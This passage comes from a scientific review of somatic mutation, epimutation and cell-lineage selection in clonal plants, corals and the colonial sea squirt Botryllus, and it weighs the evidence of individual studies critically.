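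The team tested its method by sequencing 12 samples eight more times. The original run had found only about a fifth of the mutations found in the repeats. Either the method missed 80% of the real mutations, or only 20% of the mutations it detected were real. The team calculated an age for each possibility, and these two ages set the limits of the published range.

Across the whole stand, trunks close together shared only slightly more mutations than distant ones, a smaller difference than expected. The correlation between distance and shared mutations was −0.02, and samples with a mutation in common were 264 metres apart on average, against 280 metres expected by chance. The correlation was stronger, at −0.44, among leaves from two small plots. To explain the weak pattern across the stand, the team suggests that fast-growing roots have mixed the lineages over thousands of years, or that many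 mutations never reach new trunks.

*eLife* published the preprint with two reviews, and both reviewers considered the data too weak for the conclusions. One questioned whether this kind of sequencing can detect somatic mutations reliably, since the team accepted mutations that appeared in only two of eight repeat runs, and thought the whole-stand correlation looked no stronger than chance in the team's graph. The other doubted that any new analysis could make the results reliable, and took the weak spatial pattern as a sign that many of the mutations were false positives. This reviewer also objected that the team used a mutation rate from another tree species. The team could have measured the rate in aspen by comparing branch tips, because tree rings show when two branches separated.

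Random errors would not cluster in neighbouring leaves, so at least some of the mutations are probably real. The rest may be real too, despite the weak spatial pattern. *The Seagrass Methylome Is Associated With Variation in Photosynthetic Performance* reports 1,079 somatic differences among ten shoots of one seagrass clone, with no significant link to distance, although a sample of ten could easily miss one. The estimate of Pando's age is much less secure. Its range accounts for detection errors but not for an error in the borrowed mutation rate, and doubling that rate would halve every figure. Pollen in a nearby lake shows that poplars or aspens have grown in the area for at least 15,000 years, but it could have come from aspens other than Pando.

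### Whether mutations follow time or growth

Borrowing a mutation rate would matter less if all trees gained mutations at the same speed. If most mutations are copying errors, a fast-growing tree should gain more per year because its cells divide more often, but if most come from chemical damage to DNA, growth rate should make little difference.

Satake, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with time not growth rate*, compared two related rainforest tree species in Borneo. *Shorea leprosula* thickens about three times as fast as *Shorea laevis*. The team compared DNA from seven branch tips per tree in two trees of each species, which averaged about 44 metres tall. The slow species had gained 3.7 times as many mutations per metre of growth, but the yearly rates were nearly the same, at 0.77 and 0.81 mutations per billion sites.

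A short formula explains the pattern. Let *α* be the number of copying errors per division, *β* the number of mutations from damage per year, and *τ* the time between divisions in years. The yearly mutation rate is then

*α*/*τ* + *β*

Faster growth shortens *τ* and raises only the first term. If damage causes nearly all mutations, the yearly rate hardly depends on growth, so the slow species should gain about 3.2 times as many mutations per metre as the fast one, which is the ratio of their growth rates. The measured ratio of 3.7 is close to this. Many of the mutations were changes from cytosine to thymine at sites where cytosine often carries a methyl group, which also fits damage as the cause because methylated cytosine spontaneously decays to thymine.

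The main weakness in the mutation rate estimates is the ages of the trees. Rainforest trees lack annual rings, so Satake and colleagues divided trunk diameter by recent growth rate, and estimated ages of 256 years for the slow-growing species and 66 for the fast-growing one. The growth rate for the slow-growing species came from two trees measured over 20 years. If trees of this species grew faster when young, they are younger than 256 years and gained mutations faster than estimated.

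A German forestry experiment avoids this problem. The beeches in one stand all date from 1822, and since about 1870 foresters have thinned some plots more heavily than others, which lets the remaining trees grow faster. In *Accelerated growth increases the somatic epimutation rate in trees*, Zhou, Schmied and colleagues (2025) looked for epimutations in these beeches. An epimutation is a heritable change in the chemical marking of DNA that leaves the sequence unchanged. In this study, it is the accidental gain or loss of a methyl group.

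The team compared only two trees, one felled from a moderately thinned plot and one from a heavily thinned plot. The tree from the heavily thinned plot had grown 1.8 times as fast and produced more wood cells per year. Epimutations had accumulated about 1.22 times as fast along its branches, and 1.66 times as fast in a set of genes whose epigenetic marks depend on an enzyme that works during DNA copying.

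Samples from the trunks of seven more trees support the same conclusion, but less strongly than the published ratio suggests. After subtracting the background difference between neighbouring samples, Zhou and colleagues report that opposite sides of the trunk differed 2.64 times as much in heavily thinned plots. Without the subtraction, the two groups differ by only 8%, and some of the comparisons were not significant.

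Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of change. Most epimutations probably arise when a dividing cell fails to copy its epigenetic marks, so *α* is large and their number depends on growth. The *Shorea* mutations seem to arise mostly from decay between divisions, so *β* is large and their number depends on time. Zhou and colleagues suspect that faster growth also raises the DNA mutation rate, but they did not measure that rate in the beeches.

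They also point out that yearly rates of mutation and epimutation vary by 35 to 110 times among plant species, which age alone cannot explain. That is a good argument against a universal clock, but the *Shorea* result does not require one. Two closely related trees may suffer and repair damage at similar rates even if an annual weed's rates are very different.

### Missed mutations and the shape of the crown

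Differences in how mutations are detected can affect estimates as much as real differences between species. Researchers first compared an upper and a lower branch of the Napoleon Oak in Lausanne when it was 234 years old, and found 17 mutations. In *Minimizing detection bias of somatic mutations in a highly heterozygous oak genome*, Xian, Carbonell-Bejerano and colleagues (2025) identified 198 from the same short reads, which raised the estimated yearly mutation rate about fivefold.

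Part of the gain came from a better reference genome. The oak's two copies of each chromosome differ at about 1.6% of sites, so reads from one copy can fail to match a reference built from the other. Xian and colleagues assembled a single-copy and a two-copy reference and assigned each read to the one it matched better.

They also looked for mutations that appear in a smaller share of reads. They estimated from another oak that the middle layer of the shoot tip supplies about 60% of a leaf's DNA, so a mutation in every cell of that layer appears in about 30% of reads. The outer layer supplies less than 20%, so its mutations appear in less than 10% of reads, and many studies discard mutations at that frequency as probable errors.

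In the new count, 173 of the 198 mutations were in the upper branch and only 25 in the lower one. If mutations accumulated at a constant rate, both branches should have gained about the same number since they separated. Either the method still detects mutations more easily in one branch, or the branches mutated at different rates. The evidence that some plants mutate unexpectedly slowly is therefore weaker than it looked, though the revised oak rate, about 0.25 mutations per billion sites a year, is still low.

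Johannes (2025), in *Branching architecture limits the number of fixed somatic mutations in trees*, thinks that the shape of the crown explains low counts better than faulty detection does. He modelled a tree that forks *D* times, so that it ends in 2ᴰ tips, with *m* stem cells in each growing tip and one founder cell per branch. If nearly all growth happens before the first fork, the tips share most of their history and therefore most of their mutations. If the branches separate early and then grow independently, each collects its own. The second kind of crown has more distinct mutations by a factor of

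(2ᴰ/*m*) / (1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ᴰ⁺¹)

With ten forks and three stem cells, an extreme case, the factor is about 345. Moderate changes in growth timing alter the total by a factor of two to five.

No one has yet tested Johannes's model on real crowns, and it explains only the number of different mutations in the whole crown. In the model, each tip carries the same number of mutations on average, whatever the tree's shape. Crown shape therefore cannot explain a low count along one path from trunk to tip, and it does not reduce the number of mutations that an average seed inherits.

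### Selection inside a single plant

Biologists test whether competition between cells removes harmful mutations in plants by comparing mutations that alter a protein with synonymous mutations, which leave it unchanged. Finding fewer protein-altering mutations than random mutation would produce suggests that selection has removed some of them.

In the *Shorea* trees, Satake and colleagues found about as many protein-changing mutations as expected within individual trees, but far fewer than expected between trees of the same species. They concluded that selection removes harmful mutations mainly in embryos, seeds and young plants. However, they found at most 728 mutations in any of the four trees, and few of these would have been in genes, so the test could have missed weak selection within trees.

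Other surveys have had different results. Beaulieu, Avila de Dios and Seymour (2026), in *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis*, list seven that found little or no selection within plants and two, including the 2020 study of Finnish eelgrass, that found harmful mutations being removed. They suspected that many of the surveys had too few mutations to detect selection. They identified 12,025 mutations in 28 leaves from a 149-year-old navel orange tree in Riverside, California, whereas earlier work on sweet orange had found 25 to 32. They also compared 199 sweet orange trees that growers had propagated from the same clonal lineage.

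Nearly half of the old tree's mutations lay in repetitive DNA near the ends of chromosomes, where short reads are easily mapped to the wrong place. Beaulieu and colleagues left these out of the tests for selection. They divided most of the rest into mutations found in a single leaf and mutations shared by neighbouring leaves, which must have arisen in the stem cells of a growing tip.

Nonsense mutations, which cut a protein short, were rarer than expected among the shared mutations and those that differed between propagated trees, but not among the single-leaf mutations. This pattern would be expected if damaged stem cells are outcompeted before they can contribute to new branches. A lower mutation rate in genes could not explain it alone, because that would reduce synonymous mutations too.

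The result from the propagated trees is harder to interpret because growers choose which trees to copy and are unlikely to choose sickly ones, so selection may have acted on whole trees. The shared mutations within the old tree are better evidence of competition between cells, though they come from only one tree. It is also unclear how selection could act on these mutations, since most new mutations leave the second copy of the gene intact. Beaulieu and colleagues call this a major open question.

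Beaulieu and colleagues also found that missense mutations, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another, were more common than expected among both the single-leaf and the shared mutations. Genes for stem-cell maintenance, DNA repair and defence against disease were overrepresented among the affected genes. They interpret this as positive selection, similar to the spread of mutations that drive human cancers.

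The evidence from missense mutations is weaker than the evidence that nonsense mutations are removed. When the team sequenced some samples again, it recovered 89–100% of the shared mutations but only 47–67% of those found in a single leaf. Many plant defence genes also have near-identical copies, so a read assigned to the wrong copy can look like a mutation. The missense pattern remained when the team excluded repetitive DNA, but some tests were no longer statistically significant.

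If the positive selection is real, some mutations help a cell lineage spread inside the tree, and this ability is what makes cheaters dangerous in the models. Nobody has shown that these lineages harm the orange tree, and the excess of missense mutations did not appear among the 199 propagated trees.

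## Genome sequencing of coral colonies

A coral colony starts as one swimming larva, which settles on the reef and becomes a polyp, a small tube-shaped animal with a ring of tentacles. The polyp divides repeatedly, and a thin layer of tissue keeps the resulting polyps joined as the skeleton grows beneath them. A large colony of elkhorn coral (*Acropora palmata*), a branching Caribbean species, has hundreds of thousands of polyps. Storms break off branches, which can reattach to the reef and grow into separate colonies of the same genet. Corals therefore have ramets on two scales, the polyp and the colony. Each new polyp starts from a sample of its parent's cells, so somatic genetic drift should fix mutations as it does in eelgrass. The speed of fixation depends on how many stem cells give rise to each new polyp, which nobody has counted.

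### Many mutations, none of them fixed

In *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age*, Conn, Renton and colleagues (2026) tested whether the eelgrass clock works in elkhorn coral. They sequenced eight colonies from Curaçao. Restoration workers had raised seven of these from spawned eggs and planted them on the reef, so their ages were known. Three were six years old, one was eight and three were ten. The eighth was an old colony of uncertain age. The team took five or six samples from each young colony and nine from the old one, with three or four polyps in each sample, and sequenced them to a depth of 70 to 100 reads. To find mutations, they used software that cancer researchers designed to compare a tumour with healthy tissue from the same patient. They treated each coral sample in turn as the tumour and the other samples from its colony as the healthy tissue.

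Even the six-year-old colonies had many mutations, but none was fixed (present in every cell) in any sample. If mutations had been fixed, many would have appeared by chance in slightly more than half of the reads, but none did in any colony. More than 85% of the mutations appeared in only one sample. In the old colony, the more common mutations appeared in an average of 25% of reads, so about half of the cells in the sample carried them.

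The samples cannot show whether a mutation was fixed in a single polyp. A mutation carried by every cell of one polyp but absent from three neighbouring polyps would appear in about one read in eight. But neighbouring polyps descend from a recent common ancestor, so they should all carry any mutation fixed in that ancestor. A colony that has grown for decades should have some mutations of this kind.

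Conn and colleagues suggest several reasons why it has none. One is that new polyps may start from a large pool of stem cells. Under the model behind the eelgrass clock, polyps that split into equal halves five times a year would need over 400 stem cells for a mutation to take more than 80 years to become fixed. At 80 splits a year, they would need about 6,500, compared with 7 to 12 in an eelgrass shoot tip.

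Alternatively, some stem cells may lie dormant for long periods, or specialised body cells may turn back into stem cells. Either process would enlarge the stem cell pool and reintroduce old lineages. Cells might also move between polyps through the shared tissue, though they cannot do so freely if most mutations stay in one sample. Purifying selection, the removal of harmful mutations, is the weakest of the proposed explanations. It could stop a damaging mutation from becoming fixed, but most mutations in the 87% of the elkhorn genome that does not code for proteins probably do no harm.

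The team also tested whether polyps far apart on a branch differ more than close neighbours. It genotyped 28 samples from one large branch with an array, a chip that checks 19,696 chosen sites in the genome. Distance explained only about 7% of the variation in genetic difference. Conn and colleagues describe the relationship as not significant in their text, but as weak, with a *p*-value of 0.003, in the caption of their graph. Mixing of stem cells would explain such a weak pattern, but so would genotyping errors. Vasquez Kuntz, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) write in *Inheritance of somatic mutations by animal offspring* that the array is unlikely to detect a mutation unless nearly all cells in a sample carry it. Conn and colleagues found no such mutations by sequencing, so some of the differences along the branch may be misreadings, which would not depend on distance.

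### Signs of selection

Protein-coding DNA makes up 13% of the elkhorn coral genome but contained at most 2.7% of the mutations in any sample. Conn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of strong purifying selection, better DNA repair in genes, or both.

Selection on proteins cannot fully explain why so few mutations were found in coding DNA. López-Nandam, Albright and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal* that 22% of coding sites in a related coral are synonymous. If selection removed every mutation that altered a protein and spared the synonymous ones, coding DNA would still contain about 3.2% of all mutations, but the share was lower in every elkhorn sample. Better repair of coding DNA could explain the remaining shortfall, as could falsely detected mutations in repetitive DNA outside genes.

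The evidence against positive selection is also indirect. A cell lineage that spreads because of a useful mutation carries its other mutations along, so a cluster of mutations should appear at intermediate frequencies. Conn and colleagues found no such cluster. In a stable cell population without selection, the number of mutations at frequency *f* should be proportional to 1/*f*. The young colonies fitted this curve, but at higher frequencies the old colony was closer to 1/*f*², the pattern expected in a growing population. The team thinks some lineages may have expanded, as they do in ageing human tissue, but considers the evidence too weak to conclude that they did.

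### The age of the old colony

Without fixed mutations, Conn and colleagues could not use the eelgrass clock unmodified, so they counted all the mutations in each sample and divided by the colony's age. The average rate was 0.28 mutations per million sites per year. At that rate, the nine samples from the old colony gave ages of 72 to 92 years, with a central estimate of about 81.

An earlier study used microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA that often change in length, to estimate that the same genet was at least 228 years old and possibly more than 1,100. Nobody knew how fast these markers mutate in corals, so the researchers set limits on the rate, partly by assuming that no genet was older than its shallow-water habitat, about 6,000 years. Microsatellites can also mutate back to an earlier length, which hides some changes.

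Colonies of known age are a better basis for a clock, but the range of 72 to 92 years reflects only the differences among samples from the old colony. The rate itself is much less certain, because the ten-year-old colonies had fewer mutations than the six-year-old ones. The last column shows how old the colony would be if only one age group had supplied the rate:

| Age of young colonies | Mutations per million sites | Rate per year | Implied age of the old colony |
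|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1.69 | 0.28 | 68 years |
| 8 years | 3.85 | 0.48 | 40 years |
| 10 years | 1.31 | 0.13 | 146 years |

Conn and colleagues give a margin of 0.20 on either side of their average rate, which corresponds to ages of about 40 to 234 years. The upper end overlaps the microsatellite estimate. The old colony also had more samples to compare with one another, which gave the software more chances to find mutations and may have made the colony look older.

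The old colony's genome has changed very little. On average, a sample from it had one mutation per 52,000 sites, and many of the mutations were present in only a small share of the cells.

### From the colony to its offspring

Elkhorn colonies release both eggs and sperm, and an egg normally needs sperm from another genet. In 2018, nearly all the eggs from one colony in Curaçao started to develop without any. Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues used these eggs to look for inherited mutations, which are easier to trace when there is only one parent. They took ten samples from the colony and one from each of five neighbouring colonies, all of which belonged to the same genet. The array showed 268 mutations present in some of the samples but not in most. The team then tested 41 four-month-old juveniles. Thirty had a single parent, and 11 came from eggs fertilised with frozen sperm from Florida.

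Half of the 268 mutations appeared in at least one single-parent juvenile, but not all of these matches are evidence of inheritance. In 47 of the 134 cases, the adult tissue had lost one of its two alleles. When a coral with alleles A and B fertilises itself, a quarter of its offspring have two copies of A even without inheriting a mutation, so almost every such loss should match at least one of 30 juveniles by chance.

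The other matches are stronger evidence because in 86 cases the adult tissue had gained a new allele, which self-fertilisation cannot create. Random misreadings at the array's highest estimated error rate, 0.5%, could explain about 30 of these. But some sites may be unusually prone to misreading, and the team confirmed only two of the ten mutations it checked by another method. Those ten sites were not a random sample, so this result does not give an overall error rate. The adult sample that matched both confirmed mutations came from a neighbouring colony, not the one that released the eggs. Either the mutations arose before the two colonies separated, or sperm from the neighbour reached the eggs.

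In the juveniles with two parents, 41 of the 268 mutations may have been inherited. But another 30 sites had alleles that neither normal inheritance nor the known mutations could explain, so the team treats this result as preliminary.

López-Nandam and colleagues controlled more carefully for errors in their study of *Acropora hyacinthus*, a related coral from Palau that they kept in an aquarium. About 20 minutes before spawning, they broke off branches and put each in its own vial to compare it with its own sperm. They prepared every DNA sample for sequencing twice and accepted a mutation only if it appeared in both preparations, which removed over 90% of the candidates. In seven branch-and-sperm pairs from three colonies, an average of 26% of the mutations found in only one branch also appeared in that branch's sperm.

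The team concludes that stem cells produce both body tissue and sperm throughout a colony's life. A mutation in a stem cell can therefore reach both, whereas a mutation in a specialised body cell stays in the body. If ordinary body cells turned into sperm, mutations common in a branch should also be common in its sperm, but the two frequencies were only weakly correlated. About 61% of the mutations in the sperm were absent from the branches. The 26% may be too low, since the sequencing probably missed some rare mutations in the sperm. The team also counted a lost allele as shared only if both sperm preparations lacked it, while a new allele needed to appear in only one.

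The two studies disagree about which cells pass on the mutations. Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues consider it possible that body cells turn into reproductive cells, but López-Nandam and colleagues reject this. Both found that mutations that arise after the embryonic stage can be passed on. The comparison with sperm gives the better estimate of how many are passed on, and the juveniles are evidence that offspring carrying them can survive.

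### Whether the variation helps corals adapt

Marine heatwaves are killing corals, and many biologists think sexual reproduction can't adapt them fast enough to keep up. Afiq‐Rosli and Duarte (2025), in *Adaptive Potential of Intracolonial Genetic Variability in Coral Populations*, argue that genetic differences within colonies are a neglected source of variation for rapid adaptation. In Penn State's *Elkhorn coral*, Iliana Baums, who co-wrote both elkhorn studies, described a possible mechanism in which cells with harmful mutations die, cells with useful ones spread as the colony grows, and the offspring inherit the useful mutations.

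So far there is good evidence only that somatic mutations can be inherited. No coral study described here identified a mutation that improved a polyp's survival, and Conn and colleagues found no sign that useful mutations had spread. López-Nandam and colleagues had only 94 mutations in coding DNA, too few to test reliably for selection. They found weak evidence that selection removes harmful mutations from body and stem cells, which would protect a colony without adapting it to warmer water.

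Sometimes only part of a colony bleaches, meaning that the coral there loses the algae that live in its tissue and feed it. This is only weak evidence of selection among polyps, because the surviving polyps may not have better genes. *Spatially restricted coral bleaching as an ecological manifestation of within-colony heterogeneity* notes that the algae also mutate, and that chemical marks on the coral's DNA vary across a colony. Either could explain why some polyps bleach and others don't.

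The lack of fixed mutations is a further difficulty, because if a useful mutation is present in only half of a polyp's cells, the other half may dilute its benefit, and selection among polyps will favour it less strongly. Somatic mutation also provides much less variation than sex. On the array, colonies of the same elkhorn genet had an average genetic distance of 0.0057, against 0.128 between different genets. Somatic mutation could still matter because it can create alleles that neither parent had, especially in the Caribbean, where few young corals now settle. A useful mutation might spread there without sex as broken branches grow into new colonies, but nobody has yet found one.

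### Young corals that fuse

Corals can acquire much larger genetic differences by fusing. The best-studied case is *Stylophora pistillata*, a branching coral of the Red Sea and Indo-Pacific. Its larvae often settle in groups, so young colonies soon touch. Amar, Chadwick and Rinkevich (2008), in *Coral kin aggregations exhibit mixed allogeneic reactions and enhanced fitness*, followed 544 settlers, all in groups with the same mother, for up to a year. Of 124 contacts, 51 led to lasting fusion, eight led to fusion and then rejection after about two months, and 65 never led to fusion. Rejection usually began with a visible border and often ended in dead tissue or the death of one partner.

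Adults of this species never fuse. According to *From seabed to sickbed* (Rinkevich, 2025), fusion occurs only in the first four months of life and is more common among relatives. The evidence on relatives is inconsistent. *Alloimmune maturation in the coral Stylophora pistillata* (Frank, Oren and colleagues, 1997) describes three stages of response as young corals age, starting with fusion into a stable chimera, and reports the same results for siblings and unrelated partners. *Mounting of erratic histoincompatible responses in hermatypic corals* describes a later experiment in which about half of the contacts between siblings led to fusion, but none of 83 unrelated pairs were compatible. Some siblings also rejected each other before they were two months old, so age alone does not determine the outcome.

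*Chimerism in Wild Adult Populations of the Broadcast Spawning Coral Acropora millepora* suggests that early fusion may simply happen before allorecognition has matured. Amar and colleagues instead propose that larvae gain from settling together because a larger colony holds more space. In the first month, groups of about seven or eight partners, some fused and some rejecting each other, covered 6.7 times the area of a single coral. By the seventh month the ratio was 2.6, and each partner was 64% smaller than a coral growing alone. In fused pairs, each partner was 12% larger than a single coral at first but 22% smaller by the seventh month. After a year, 85% of the large groups were alive, compared with 54% of single corals, but the overall difference in survival was not significant. A group may also survive when most of its members have died.

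### Telling a chimera from a mosaic

In *Spatial distribution of conspecific genotypes within chimeras of the branching coral*, Guerrini, Shefy and colleagues (2021) let *Stylophora* larvae fuse into chimeras, grew the colonies on the reef for up to 25 months, and cut nine of them into pieces for microsatellite testing. A coral from one egg normally has at most two alleles at any site, one from each parent, so a third allele suggests a second genet. A mutation could also produce a third allele, but the team had watched these colonies fuse, and two unfused colonies of the same age showed no variation.

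Four of the nine colonies still showed signs of two or more genets, including one after 25 months. In one colony, four pieces contained both genets, while a piece at the base contained only one and the piece next to it contained only the other. A branch that breaks off such a colony may therefore start either a new chimera or a colony with one genet.

The other five colonies may have lost a partner, or the test may have missed one. When Guerrini and colleagues mixed DNA from two corals in known proportions, the rarer one had to supply at least 35% of the DNA to show up in about a third of the marker tests. Siblings are even harder to tell apart because they share many alleles.

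Whole genomes make it easier to tell chimerism from somatic mutation because fusion adds differences at many more sites. López-Nandam and colleagues ruled out chimerism in their colonies because the branches differed at far fewer sites than two separate genets from the same reef. On the elkhorn coral array, Vasquez Kuntz and colleagues treat samples as parts of one genet if their genetic distance is below 0.032. Full siblings have an average distance of 0.064, so even a chimera of siblings should be detectable if each sample contains mostly one partner.

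If a sample contains a mixture of cells from two genets, the share of reads carrying each allele can help distinguish chimerism from somatic mutation. If the second genet supplies a tenth of the cells, alleles found only in that genet will appear in about 10% of reads where it has two copies and 5% where it has one, across the whole genome. Somatic mutations arise at different times and in different cells, so their frequencies are more scattered.

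## Fusion and breeding experiments with the sea squirt Botryllus

The coral experiments did not trace which partner's cells produced a chimera's eggs and sperm. *Botryllus schlosseri*, a colonial sea squirt of harbours and sheltered bays, is better suited to tracing this. Its colonies can fuse at any age and then share one blood supply. Researchers can also cut a colony into pieces that grow separately, so they can repeat the same pairing with genetically identical partners.

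*Botryllus schlosseri as a Unique Colonial Chordate Model* describes how a colony begins. A fertilised egg develops into a swimming, tadpole-like larva in about six days. Within hours of hatching, the larva settles on a surface and turns into a small filter-feeding animal. This animal grows buds, which grow buds in turn. Each body in the colony, called a zooid, is about two millimetres long, has its own gut and heart, and sits with several others in a star-shaped ring. A clear jelly surrounds the zooids, and the blood vessels running through it connect them all and end at the colony's edge in blind sacs called ampullae.

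The zooids are the ramets of this species. Each grows one to four buds, and at the end of each seven-day cycle all the old zooids die together and the buds replace them. Laboratory colonies live for six months to more than two years, so a colony can replace all its zooids a hundred times.

*Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* (Fentress and De Tomaso, 2023) describes germline stem cells that renew themselves throughout a colony's life. Each week, some settle and mature into eggs or sperm. Others keep dividing and migrate to the new buds over about 48 hours, during which they also appear in the shared blood vessels.

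Fentress and De Tomaso describe *Botryllus* as having a separate germline, although biologists often list colonial sea squirts among the animals that never separate germline from soma. In their account, the embryo sets its germ cells aside early, and the adult's germline stem cells do not produce the rest of the body. Such a germline should keep out mutations from the colony's own body cells, but not another colony's germline stem cells, which can arrive through the blood after the colonies fuse.

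### From contact to fusion or rejection

When two growing colonies meet, their ampullae touch first. In compatible colonies, the touching vessels fuse and blood flows between the partners. In incompatible colonies, an inflammatory reaction kills tissue where the ampullae meet and leaves dark scars called points of rejection.

A single locus, or position in the genome, determines whether two colonies fuse or reject each other. Researchers have since mapped the genes there. Each colony carries two alleles at the locus, and two colonies fuse if they share at least one allele and reject each other if they share none. For example, a colony with alleles A and B fuses with a BC colony, and the BC colony fuses with a CD colony, but AB and CD reject each other.

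Rinkevich estimates that a single population has 100 to 300 alleles at the fusion locus. Differences elsewhere in the genome do not affect whether two colonies fuse, so a colony will fuse with an otherwise different partner that shares one allele and reject a close relative that shares none. With so many alleles, unrelated colonies rarely share one, so most fused colonies in the wild are probably relatives.

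Rejection is less uniform than the rule that predicts it. The full set of scars can take ten days to form, some touching ampullae never form one, and some pairs of colonies repeatedly show no reaction. The reaction also depends on where the tissues meet. When researchers bypassed the ampullae by transplanting whole zooids between incompatible colonies, the recipients still eliminated the grafts, but without the dead tissue typical of a natural border.

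### Whose offspring a fused colony bears

In the 1970s Sabbadin and Zaniolo used inherited pigments to test whether germ cells move between fused colonies (described in Ballarin, Karahan and colleagues, 2021, *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates*). One partner had the genotype AAbb and the other aaBB, where capital letters stand for dominant alleles of two pigment genes. After a period of fusion, the two researchers separated the partners and crossed each with an aabb colony, which has neither dominant allele.

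An AAbb colony can pass on only A and b, so all its offspring from this cross should show trait A and none should show trait B. Yet some showed B without A, and some offspring of the aaBB colonies showed A without B. These offspring must have come from the former partner's germ cells. Separated colonies went on producing them for up to 15 budding cycles, and in a few cases all of a colony's offspring came from the partner's germ cells, a takeover that biologists call germ-cell parasitism.

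Eggs, as well as germline stem cells, can cross between fused colonies. Chadwick-Furman and Weissman (2003), in *Effects of Allogeneic Contact on Life-History Traits of the Colonial Ascidian*, mention that one partner can hold and brood the other's eggs for several cycles, so a few eggs left behind at separation could explain some early foreign offspring. Leftover eggs don't explain 15 cycles of foreign offspring well, because the colony had replaced its zooids 15 times by then. Stem cells that settle in each new generation of buds explain the persistence much better.

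DNA markers later made it possible to type each tissue separately. In *Coexistence and Possible Parasitism of Somatic and Germ Cell Lines in Chimeras*, Pancer, Gershon and Rinkevich (1995) typed the blood, zooids and gonads of 22 chimeras made from 12 combinations of genotypes. A year later Stoner and Weissman published results from chimeras in a marina in Monterey, California. Chadwick-Furman and Weissman report that 30% of those field chimeras showed little or no takeover of either body or germline, so takeover is common outside the laboratory but not universal. Further work confirmed that a parasite's cells can produce both eggs and sperm, and that these can take part in fertilisation.

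### Winners and losers

A 1999 experiment tested whether the same genotype wins again when fresh pieces of the same two colonies are fused. The winner of a single takeover might have won because its colony was larger or healthier at the time, rather than because it had better stem cells. The researchers genotyped body tissue and gametes two to five months after fusion. The same genotypes won repeatedly, and they formed a ranking. Pieces of a colony kept its rank through many rounds of budding, so the ability to win passes from zooid to zooid with the rest of the genome.

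It may also pass from parents to their sexual offspring, but this is harder to establish. The 1999 work traced winners and losers through a pedigree, and the pattern suggested that it is inherited this way. Such a pedigree can't show how many genes are involved, and Fentress and De Tomaso still described the mechanism as unknown in 2023.

Transplants showed that winning colonies owe their advantage to their cells, not to bodies that are better hosts for those cells. Laird, De Tomaso and Weissman (2005), in *Stem Cells Are Units of Natural Selection in a Colonial Ascidian*, moved cells from one colony to another without fusing the colonies and reproduced the rankings for both body and germline. In the transplants that Fentress and De Tomaso describe, germline stem cells from a winner produced gametes inside a loser, but cells from a loser produced none inside a winner.

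The 2005 paper concludes that stem cells are units of natural selection, and *Stem cells are units of natural selection for tissue formation* (Weissman 2015) extends this conclusion to cancer. The conclusion is reasonable within a chimera, because the stem cells differ, they pass on their differences, and some leave far more descendants than others. But all the stem cells of a winning colony inherited their advantage from the same fertilised egg, so selection among the cells is also selection between two genets. A stem cell that mutated and then displaced the others in its own colony would show selection among cells without selection between genets. The experiments did not look for such a cell, so they provide evidence about conflict after fusion but little about conflict after mutation.

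### What the winning cells do differently

Fentress and De Tomaso tested whether winning and losing cells behave differently. To find clear cases, they let compatible colonies fuse, kept them for at least six weekly cycles and then genotyped ten testes. They ran this test three times for each pair of genotypes. In 15% of the pairs, all 30 testes came from one partner, and the team chose three such pairs for further work. A sample of 30 would miss a partner that supplied a tenth of the testes only about 4% of the time, so these takeovers were complete or nearly so.

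The team then isolated germline stem cells from winners and losers and placed 50,000 at a time on a filter with fine pores. The filter sat above sphingosine-1-phosphate, a molecule that developing buds release and that attracts germline stem cells. After four hours, more winner cells than loser cells had crossed. The difference was smaller without the attractant. Winner cells had mostly crossed in large clusters, while loser cells had mostly crossed in small clusters or singly.

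The gene for Jagged, a surface protein through which cells signal to their neighbours, was also about eight times as active in winner cells. Treating loser cells with a growth factor raised their Jagged activity, cluster size and migration to about the winners' level. Drugs that block one signalling pathway inside the cell lowered all three in winners. Because the three traits changed together, the team could not tell from these treatments which of them causes the others. The team also did not test whether loser cells treated with the growth factor can take over a colony's testes.

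The last experiment used living colonies instead of a filter. The team dyed winner and loser cells different colours, injected both into colonies of the loser genotype, and examined the sites in the new buds where gametes develop. After 24 hours, about 70% of these sites contained dyed cells, between one and five each, and winners outnumbered losers by 1.9 to 1. The paper's methods and results sections are inconsistent about which dye went into which cells. If the team never swapped the dyes, a difference in how well the dyes stain could account for part of this small gap.

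A small weekly advantage can still be enough for a takeover, because the stem cells compete again in every generation of buds. Suppose that two partners begin with equal numbers of stem cells, that one partner's cells settle 1.9 times as often as the other's each week, and that only the cells that settle supply the next week's migrants. After six cycles the ratio is 1.9⁶, or about 47 to 1, and the winner holds 98% of the germline. The assumption about migrants is a simplification, since most of the injected cells were still circulating when the team looked. The arithmetic is the same as for the cheaters in the growth models, with rounds of settling instead of cell division.

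### Takeover of the body

Foreign cells can also persist in the rest of the body after two colonies separate. One sign of this is that the colonies change which others they accept. An AC colony should always fuse with a BC colony and always reject a BD colony. Ballarin and colleagues describe experiments in which AC and AD colonies stayed fused for at least four days before researchers separated them. Afterwards, colonies sometimes fused with and sometimes rejected the same kind of partner. In a few cases this inconsistency lasted for up to two years, far longer than any zooid lives, so cells from the old partner must have kept renewing themselves. Protein and DNA tests also found markers of both partners in separated colonies.

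It is less clear how much of the body these cells can build. Fentress and De Tomaso state that only germline stem cells and the precursors of blood cells move between fused colonies. On that account, a zooid can have muscles and a gut of one genotype and make gametes of the other, and a partner's cells could replace the blood but not grow new zooids of their own.

In laboratory chimeras, the zooids of one partner often shrink and vanish over weeks or months while the other partner's survive, a process called resorption. Which partner is resorbed also follows a ranking. Rinkevich, Saito and Weissman (1993), in *A Colonial Invertebrate Species that Displays a Hierarchy of Allorecognition Responses*, followed 121 chimeric pairs within a pedigree and found that the direction of resorption was repeatable and apparently inherited. Rinkevich, Weissman and Shapira, in *Alloimmune hierarchies and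 stress-induced reversals in the resorption of chimeric protochordate colonies*, report that mothers always resorbed offspring they had produced by self-fertilisation. But among more than 20 chimeras made from each of two pairs of genotypes, the usual direction reversed in two or three cases, which the paper links to stress.

In some chimeras, one partner's zooids disappeared completely, but the gonads of the surviving zooids contained only the vanished partner's genotype. The visible colony therefore does not reliably show which partner is reproducing. In these chimeras, the surviving zooids were feeding and housing the vanished partner's offspring, and the vanished partner no longer had to maintain zooids of its own.

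### Whether fusion pays

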